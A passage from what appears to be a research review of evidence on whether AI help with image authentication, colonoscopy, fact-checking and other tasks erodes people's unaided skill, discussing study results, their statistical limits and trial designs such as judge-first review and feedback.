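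The data are too limited to support that. The reported percentages imply that each correlation rests on about 48 cases. The chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of them, so the finding depends on how the eight cases without such questions turned out. With 48 cases, a correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value from about 0.01 to 0.53. The result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and 21 such tests would be expected to produce about one result that strong by chance alone.

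The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Guiding questions correlated most strongly with accuracy *before* the chat, at 0.46. Rani and colleagues think that questions in one session may have helped people in the next. But the chatbot encouraged people who were right and argued with people who were wrong, so better judges may have had different conversations. If accuracy before and after the chat correlated at 0.5 (a guess), controlling for accuracy before the chat would shrink the 0.29 correlation between guiding questions and accuracy after it to about 0.08. Researchers would have to assign guiding questions at random to find out whether people learn anything from them.

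Pointing out flaws in the picture, the move most relevant to image authentication, occurred in only 11 of the 48 cases. Its correlation with accuracy was weakly positive during the chat (0.23) and after it (0.18), but neither result was significant.

### Other tests after the help has gone

The best controlled evidence on unaided judgement after AI help comes from Churina and colleagues, and it concerns written claims. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One saw an AI verdict with its sources, one used an AI system that guided them through the evidence, and one read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group of 321, who checked the claims themselves. Ten days after their first session, the participants who returned judged five new claims without AI help, and those in the first three groups also rejudged five old ones.

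| Group | Old claims, first test → ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 58% → 49% | 61% |
| AI verdict with sources | 85% → 58% | 61% |
| AI-guided review | 84% → 58% | 59% |
| Own checking | not retested | 77% |

People who had used AI judged new claims about as well as those who had read unrelated news. They showed no detectable gain or loss in skill, although the margins of error are wide enough to include a change of several points in either direction. They had used the AI in only one session, which is little time for a skill to decay.

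The skilling effect, though, compares AI users with people who made the *same* judgements unaided. The fourth group is the closest match for those people, and AI users did 16 to 18 points worse than that group. If the gap is real, it is a case of never-skilling, in which the AI replaced practice that would have taught people something.

The gap is hard to trust because members of the fourth group joined separately instead of being randomly assigned, and only 46% of them returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been more capable or more interested, although Churina and colleagues report that the advantage remained after a pessimistic correction for dropout. The instructions also let people use any tools, possibly including chatbots.

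*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in the United States, India and Singapore, followed people for a week after they received fact-checking help. Chatbot users' advantage over an unassisted control group shrank slightly, while the groups given links or static help showed no such change. The shrinkage was not quite significant (p = 0.09), and a fading benefit is different from a loss of skill.

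No published experiment appears to have given people an image detector, taken it away, and compared their unaided accuracy with that of people who never had one. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and Boyd and colleagues ended while people still had the detector's help. Adding a final set of faces judged without help, and a group that worked alone throughout, would have made either experiment a short test of the skilling effect. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of repeated exposure to deepfake videos with sound, calls for controlled experiments that include performance on unseen material, but it did not test AI assistance.

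Researchers have run tests of this kind on other skills, including logic puzzles. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with the puzzles did worse once it was gone.

### A design that would isolate the effect

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial, called a stepped double wedge, that could separate a loss of skill from the other explanations. It randomly assigns people to have help always, never, only after a certain point, or only until a certain point. Here is how it might look for an image detector over four months.

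| Group | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | detector | detector | detector | detector |
| Never | alone | alone | alone | alone |
| Starts in February | alone | detector | detector | detector |
| Starts in March | alone | alone | detector | detector |
| Starts in April | alone | alone | alone | detector |
| Stops in February | detector | alone | alone | alone |
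| Stops in March | detector | detector | alone | alone |
| Stops in April | detector | detector | detector | alone |

To estimate the skilling effect after three months of use, a researcher subtracts the April accuracy of people who never had the detector from that of people who have just lost it. Both groups judge the same images alone and have spent three months in the study, so harder fakes or growing boredom would lower both scores and cancel out. The March comparison estimates the effect after two months in the same way, and its unassisted group can also include people who have not yet started using the detector. Together, the comparisons show whether any loss grows with longer use.

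Comparing the people who start in April with the "never" group shows what the detector does for a first-time user. The difference between the "always" group and those same beginners shows the effect of getting used to the detector, including any growth in automation bias. The people who stop in February then work alone for two more months, so their later scores could show whether any lost skill recovers, a question that Rani and colleagues' data do not answer.

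The design needs a lot of people because it divides them into many groups. Under Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a four-month trial with 200 people would put about 36 in the "never" group, 30 in the "always" group, 24 to 29 in each group that starts late, and only 17 to 21 in each group that stops. The April estimate of the skilling effect would compare 21 people with 36. If everyone judged 50 images a month and their scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the trial would probably not detect a loss smaller than about eight points. A simpler trial, with 100 people who lose the detector in April and 100 who never had it, could detect a loss of about four points, but it would not show how the loss developed.

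Few trials have come close to testing this, and most of those in Wang and Baiocchi's review ignored changes in behaviour. The median trial had 89 participants, who made 28 decisions each, probably too few for a habit to form, let alone for a skill to fade. In 52 of the trials, researchers randomly chose which of each person's decisions came with AI help. People in such trials make most of their unaided decisions after having had some help, and there is no group that never had help to compare them with.

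With images, the hardest part might be keeping the "never" group unassisted, because anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Trattner recommends that remote studies check for outside help and report the limits of those checks. If people in the "never" group use chatbots in their own time, the two groups become more alike, and the trial will underestimate any effect the detector has on its users' skill.

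## Whether doctors lose skill after working with AI

The most direct evidence on how months of AI help affect a visual skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and draws it slowly back, watching a screen for adenomas, which are benign growths that can turn into cancer. Even a careful doctor misses some. AI software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Colonoscopy resembles image authentication in that a person searches images for something easily missed while software marks what looks suspicious.

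The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor missed, so the rate mixes the doctor's skill with the patients' health:

detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

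If the rate falls, doctors may be missing more adenomas, or fewer of their patients may have any.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

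Before the AI software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level (0.53 to 0.89).

No other measure changed significantly.

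| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient who had any found | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that some critics find these results hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first row is a weak objection because adenomas per examination fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, though this count varies so much between patients that the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, were so rare that their true rate could have halved or risen by half without the study detecting it.

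The figure in the second row stayed at 1.9. If doctors had started overlooking individual adenomas, they would probably also have found fewer in the patients who had several, so the steady figure fits a change in the patients slightly better than a change in the doctors. But its margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so the decline expected from lost skill could have gone undetected.

The fall was also uneven. Detection rates dropped by 8 and 12 percentage points at the two centres that had started highest, and by about 1 and 4 points at the others. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The men's smaller drop could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues note that unusually high starting rates tend to fall on their own (regression to the mean). Because a few doctors accounted for most of the fall, something that affected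 only them could have caused it.

### Did the patients change?

The study had no comparison centres that went without AI throughout, so it cannot isolate AI's effect on doctors' skill. Something else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate.

The patients seen after the AI arrived were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. These differences are too small to explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so even if the share of younger patients had risen by ten percentage points, the overall rate would have fallen by only about two points. The higher share of men should have raised the rate slightly.

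Differences that the researchers could not measure are a bigger worry. The reason for the examination was missing for 35% of patients before the AI arrived and 40% afterwards, and detection rates can vary widely with the reason. At three Norwegian clinics, doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer but only 30% of patients with symptoms (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks such differences probably remain after the adjustment. Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

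The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 of these examinations, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take other patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only patients from outside the programme, so some of the increase replaced screening work, and the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, also provides a little evidence against tiredness. Doctors working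 without AI found adenomas in 39% of their first three patients of the day and 41% of later ones. That does not rule out the effect of a busy winter, and the suspension makes it more important to know who the new patients were.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found alone before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Something seems to have lowered detection in the examinations with AI as well as in those without it.

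If the doctors had been as skilled as before but a fifth fewer patients had had adenomas, the detection rate would have been about 22% without AI and 27% with it, close to what the centres recorded. A loss of skill that the software only partly offset would produce about the same figures, so these data fit both explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues favour lost skill as the explanation for their results. They suggest that AI may have looked useful in many randomised trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group had already come to depend on it. A large American study makes this unlikely as a general explanation. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that 42 veterans' facilities received AI and 97 did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at those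 without it, where the study's software could not have weakened anyone's skill.

That study did not test the doctors with the software off. If some of the 42 facilities had switched it off for a few months, a comparison with the other 97 would have measured the effect on skill on a far larger scale than any study has. It is probably too late to do this now, because the veterans' health service used the results to justify buying the software for all its facilities.

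### Lost ability or changed attention

Even if the Polish doctors missed more adenomas, they may not have lost the ability to spot them. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months and thinks their habits may have changed instead.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call such a change "skill reallocation". When software reliably watches for growths, they argue, a doctor can spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

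Their account is plausible, but the Polish data show no sign of the benefit. If the doctors had put the saved effort to good use, one might expect examinations to go better with AI than before it, but they did not.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are more worried in their letter, published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. They suggest that doctors who work this way are looking for the software's marks instead of for polyps. But the experiment only shows what doctors do while the marks are available. To explain the Polish result, their eyes would have to keep moving less after the software is gone.

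The Polish study did not record withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back. Shorter times on days without AI would suggest that doctors were hurrying or making less effort. If they had looked for just as long and still found less, poorer searching would be a more likely explanation, though the patients could still have been different.

A doctor who has stopped scanning carefully might recover as soon as someone points it out, but one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale growth would need retraining. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

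### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Doctors counted as experienced if they had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies beforehand. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Yuichi Mori took part in both this study and the Polish one.

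| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group got significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the interval excludes a decline as large as the one in Poland (an odds ratio of 0.69), but not a smaller one. An odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would be consistent with both studies.

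The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on but had no measurable effect afterwards. Their final rate of 36.3%, which would mean they kept more than half of their gain, is misleading because three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and two of those three had started with the lowest rates in the group. If each doctor had contributed the same share of examinations as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below the starting point. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for such differences between doctors.

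The experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it, so their stable skill is only weak evidence that relying on AI doesn't erode skill.

The study also lacked a group that never had AI. For the inexperienced doctors, the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, and they would normally have improved in that time. A loss of skill caused by the software could have cancelled out that improvement. Because the study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, it would also have missed any decline in finding smaller adenomas, which count in full towards the Polish detection rate.

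Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors might therefore perform worse without AI while they are still using it on other days, then recover once they know they no longer have it. A change in attention would explain that better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian doctors did no unaided examinations during the AI phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided performance had declined.

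Doctors at a Japanese hospital alternated between working with and without AI for three years, after the hospital installed it in half of its examination rooms. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the doctors' progress with a running total that rises when results beat expectations and falls when they do not. In the rooms without AI, doctors whose detection rates had been at least 25% before the AI was installed kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

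This is evidence that alternating is not enough to cause a lasting decline. But it comes from a single hospital, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also contrasts the result with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but that description is wrong because every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.

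*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In the rooms without AI, doctors found large adenomas significantly more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. If distraction is the cause, the harm occurs while the software is running and involves no loss of skill.

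Another possible explanation is that more of the seriously ill patients ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the researchers' efforts to match the two groups. It would be surprising if boxes on a screen made experienced doctors miss half of all invasive cancers. If the groups did differ in this way, the detection rates in the rooms without AI are also a less reliable guide to the doctors' unaided skill.

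### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

All of these studies concern people who had already learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Never-skilling would show up in doctors who trained with AI, and the one study of such doctors found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each doctor did after training, for three Polish doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and hard to see (12.5% against 7.1%).

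With 6,000 patients, the difference is statistically highly significant, but the comparison is between two groups of only three trainees. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. When trainees differ that much, two groups of three will often be four or five percentage points apart by chance. The study is therefore only a reason not to assume that early AI help prevents learning. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled five randomised trials, names unaided performance after AI-assisted training as the priority for future research.

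Almost no research on deskilling exists outside colonoscopy. No published study appears to have tested radiologists or pathologists without AI after a long period of using it. Some studies use the word "deskilling" for something else. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight trainee radiologists score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays, some with AI and some without. They use "resilience to deskilling" to mean the ability to resist the AI's errors while it is on the screen, which is resistance to automation bias, the problem that the mammography experiment with wrong suggestions showed. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that there is no direct evidence of deskilling.

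In an October 2026 review, Sánchez bases the case for lost skill on the Polish study alone and calls it a "signal", meaning a result that needs confirmation. The review does not cover the Norwegian or Japanese studies, which weaken that case.

### Which skills pilots lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and they seem to lose some skills more readily than others. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots' ability to fly by hand remained largely intact. But the pilots got worse at the mental tasks of keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more.

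Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation also diminishes manual flying skills. The two findings are compatible if those skills decline without disappearing.

Judging a photograph has more in common with noticing that an instrument reading does not make sense, which is the kind of skill that faded, than with manual skill. If the analogy holds, a picture editor who relies on a detector might still recognise a malformed hand when someone points to it, but be slower to wonder whether the picture needs checking.

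### What applies to judging images

Using AI in colonoscopy may change doctors' attention before it changes their ability, and this possibility applies well to image verification. If experienced doctors search less thoroughly when the software is off, people used to a detector could look less carefully at a picture that comes without a verdict. A test of their unaided accuracy might miss this, because being asked whether a picture is fake would prompt them to look carefully.

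The size of the Polish decline does not apply to judging images, because those doctors had decades of skill to lose and the centres with the lowest starting detection rates declined least. Many people start near chance at recognising AI-generated images. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who performed better only while the software was running, may be a better guide to what happens to these people, although even they had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

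Doctors also get better feedback than most people who look at pictures online, because a laboratory examines the growths they remove. When the software marks an adenoma that the doctor had missed and the laboratory confirms it, the doctor learns of a mistake that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Someone who checks a photograph with a detector can learn from the result in this way only if they later find out whether it was correct.

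Finally, doctors who use colonoscopy software still have to steer the camera, watch the whole video and decide about each marked spot, so they keep practising. But a person who uploads a picture to a detector can read the answer without studying the picture. The Norwegian and Japanese results are therefore only limited reassurance about image detectors.

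## Why some kinds of AI help teach and others do not

AI help could weaken a person's judgement of images in at least four ways. She may practise less, because she uses the detector for cases she would otherwise have worked out herself. She may still examine each picture, but with less effort. She may stop making her own guesses, and so never find out which were wrong. Or she may attend to the verdict instead of the picture, and so not learn what in the image supported it.

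| Cause | What to expect once the detector is gone | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Less practice | A loss that builds up over months, or learning that never happens | Judging enough images alone |
| Less effort per image | Hasty answers and giving up, even after brief use | Anything that makes people look for longer |
| No feedback on one's own guess | No improvement, and misplaced confidence | Guessing first, then learning the truth |
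| Attention on the verdict | Little learning, even from a detector that is always right | Help that leaves out the answer |

No published experiment appears to have separated these causes with images. The closest ones used fractions, reading, logic puzzles and nutrition, where people reason from numbers, words or facts instead of looking for small visual differences. They are better evidence of how people respond to help than of how much skill people would lose by using an image detector.

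### Losing AI help after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked on fraction problems, and one group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. The chatbot already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with better controls, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

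| Problems done alone at the end | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot. The second experiment screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank to six points but was still statistically significant, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

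Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, so people give up sooner. But the AI group had also practised less. People without the chatbot worked through the early problems themselves and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Someone who has not learned how to do a hard problem has a good reason to skip it, so the results fit less practice and feedback about as well as they fit less effort. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers. A picture editor whose name is on the decision might try harder.

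In the second experiment, people also reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the chatbot. Because people chose how to use it, the hints may not explain the difference. The 12% who had the chatbot but said they had not used it solved 89%, far more than the group that never had it, although neither group had any help. People who turn down help seem to differ from others in ways that the pretest did not detect, and people who ask for hints may differ too.

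### How much people keep working out for themselves

Wu and colleagues came closer to separating the amount of help from the amount of thinking. Their 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's position but lost the participant points. The researchers randomly assigned participants to lose a few points per request, lose many, or have no help available.

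All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, improving by 1.95 objects a minute without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. Cheap help seems to have slowed learning, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling, but the evidence for a difference between cheap help and none was weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). By the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none.

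The researchers also calculated each person's "solo share", the proportion of solving time before their first request for help. People with a higher solo share improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. An extra minute of solo work during the 20 minutes was associated with a 1.5% rise in later accuracy and a 2.5% fall in solving time. The link was barely distinguishable from zero, and people who enjoy puzzles may both wait longer to ask for help and learn faster.

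If the same is true of images, how often someone consults a detector is a poor guide to their risk of losing skill. Someone who studies every picture for 20 seconds before checking it could keep more of her skill than someone who also checks every picture but goes straight to the verdict.

### Explanations with and without answers

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports an older set of experiments on whether people learn from AI advice that comes with reasons. Participants saw two meals and chose which contained more of a particular nutrient. Each question required knowing one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up three times with different meals, first as a test, then with some form of help, then as a test again. The simulated AI was always right.

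The table gives the average learning score. For someone who improved, the score is the share of the possible improvement they achieved, so a rise from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5. The last column shows how much the same people learned about other facts when they were told only whether their answer was correct.

| Help with the middle question | Learning with this help | Learning with "correct" or "not quite" only |
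|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own guess first, then AI's answer and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| AI's explanation without an answer | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices while they had it, but only the explanation without an answer taught them anything measurable. A repeat with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people given the answer didn't need to think about the explanation, while those given only the explanation had to work out what it implied.

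Surprisingly, guessing first did not help. In the same experiment, people answered some questions with no AI, then learned whether they were right and read the same explanation. Their learning score on those facts was 0.35, against 0.12 when the explanation came from the AI. In both cases they had guessed and then seen the right answer. One difference is that people had been told the AI was usually but not always right, so when it disagreed with them, they could not be sure who was wrong. People may learn more from a correction when they know it is true. A detector's verdict is also uncertain, so it may be a poor substitute for feedback known to be correct.

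Later work suggests that AI can teach while still giving an answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. Some saw ordinary reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw why the AI's choice was better than the one people were most likely to make. On a final test without AI, people who had seen this comparison got 47% right, those who had seen ordinary reasons got 39%, and those who had worked alone throughout got 32%, after adjusting for earlier scores.

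People who worked alone had the most practice but learned the least, so practice by itself taught little in a single session. The comparison probably helped because it addressed a mistake people were about to make. For a photograph, a similar explanation might read, "The blurred background may look suspicious, but cameras do that. The earrings are the problem, because they do not match." Such an explanation would not protect people from the AI's errors, though, since participants followed 58% of its wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation.

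### Judging first and seeing the verdict second

In a judge-first design, the viewer looks at the picture and answers "real" or "AI-generated", perhaps with a confidence rating, before seeing the detector's verdict. She can then look at the picture again and change her answer. Farooq and de Vreese used this order with images, and *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment by Groh and colleagues that used it with deepfake videos. Both experiments were about how advice changes people's answers, and neither tested whether judging first preserves skill.

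The design seems to reduce automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested it alongside two similar designs, one that made people wait for the advice and one that made them ask for it. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three slower designs and 49% for people with no AI. The slower designs removed a little under half of the harm from wrong advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was almost the same with the slower designs as with immediate advice (57% against 56%).

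The evidence that people learn from judging before they see the AI's answer is weaker. Gajos and Mamykina found no learning from it. In the exercise experiment, people who chose first and then saw a comparison with their own choice scored 43% on the final test. They did better than people who had worked alone, but not significantly differently from people who had seen ordinary reasons.

Many people also dislike it. Participants in *To Trust or to Think* found the slower designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. Buçinca and colleagues found that judging first made people feel less competent and less in control, although they learned about as much as people who saw the same kind of explanation immediately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a general trade-off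 in which the measures that best reduce over-reliance are often the most frustrating.

People may also make up for the extra effort by relying on the AI more later. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports a writing task in which people sometimes had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. They relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first. If a newsroom required a first guess on only some images, its staff might look less carefully at the others.

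### Hints about where to look

A hint, such as an outline around a hand or a suggestion to compare the shadows, points to something worth checking in an image and leaves the decision to the viewer. It should keep the viewer's attention on the image, because they have to look at it to decide.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, compared alerts with answers in games played by about 300 chess players. At critical moments, the software sometimes showed players the best move and sometimes only alerted them that the moment was important. Players who saw the best move did better on that move but then made more mistakes and took longer on the next ones. Players who got only the alert improved less at that moment but played better afterwards. For strong players, an alert alone gave over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move. Novices benefited less from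 alerts and often needed more explicit help.

Some of the later mistakes may be specific to chess, because a player who copies a move without understanding it has to continue from an unfamiliar position. A viewer's next picture does not depend on the last one. The result for novices is more worrying, since most people who check images are novices. The heatmaps in the earlier face experiment did not help, perhaps because they showed where to look but not what was wrong. A more specific hint might do better, but it could also teach a false cue if the detector is mistaken. A chatbot's guiding questions are also hints, but the month-long study of AI-generated news had too little data to show whether they help.

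People can also mark the suspicious areas themselves. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) showed 363 people pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. Participants chose between them and then highlighted the parts of the image that supported their choice. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% in an earlier study by Shen and colleagues that used the same task without highlighting.

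The 19-point difference is larger than most training lessons achieve, but the two groups were not randomly assigned. Having to draw on every image may have discouraged careless participants, and it made everyone spend longer on each pair, which may help on its own. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people recognised whether content was AI-generated 56.4% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 47.8% when they were quicker, though this too is only a correlation. Randomly asking half of a group to mark images would be an easy way to test whether marking itself helps, and a final round without marking would show whether the habit of looking closely lasts.

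### Feedback after each guess

The clearest randomised test of immediate feedback used text rather than images. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 2025) gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each with one passage by a person and one by GPT-4o. A randomly assigned group learned after every pair whether they had told the two passages apart correctly.

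People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people without it. With each pair, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% for people who had feedback, but again did not rise with practice for those who had none. At that rate, someone with feedback who started at 55% would reach about 74% after 16 more pairs.

The feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting a false belief. Many people assumed that a human had written the more readable passage. Without feedback, their odds of being right were nearly eight times higher when this was true. The odds were only about three times higher with feedback, so people were relying on the belief less. Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which matters when someone is deciding whether to overrule a detector. People without feedback did worse than chance when they felt most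 certain, whereas the most confident people in the feedback group were usually right.

Feedback has worked less reliably with images and video. Ten practice images with feedback did not improve accuracy in Geissler and colleagues' experiment. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, 110 people judged 40 videos, were told after each one whether it was real or fake, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on the first set and from 60% to 68% on a second set of 40. These gains are small given that people had already seen the answer to every video, and they changed 18% to 20% of their correct answers to wrong ones. People may remember little from feedback that labels a video fake without showing what gave it away.

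Feedback may also help people learn when to believe an AI's explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do slightly better, but that result was uncertain. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none randomly varied it. The studies also measured performance with the AI present, so they do not show what people could do alone.

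The main obstacle is that people who check pictures seldom learn the truth.

### A verification desk that tests itself

A newsroom can get round this by giving its staff regular practice on images whose origin it already knows. There is little direct evidence that such practice preserves skill. In the colonoscopy studies, which offer the closest evidence, doctors who regularly worked without AI kept up their detection rates in Japan but not in Poland. Practising on known images is at least safer than switching the detector off for real ones, because a mistake on a test image harms nobody.

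Suppose a verification desk has six people, who judge 80% of images correctly without a detector. Their editor wants to know if their unaided accuracy falls to 70%. She collects photographs from the agency's own photographers and AI-generated images that the staff have made themselves, and sends some of each through messaging apps so they look like the images the desk usually receives. Software mixes them into the queue at random. It hides the detector's verdict on every image, including those from real work, until the person has answered, because hiding it only on test images would reveal which ones were tests. After each test image, it shows the correct answer and a short explanation.

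The editor then compares accuracy on the test images in two periods. If p₁ is the earlier accuracy and p₂ the later one, the number of test images needed in each period is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

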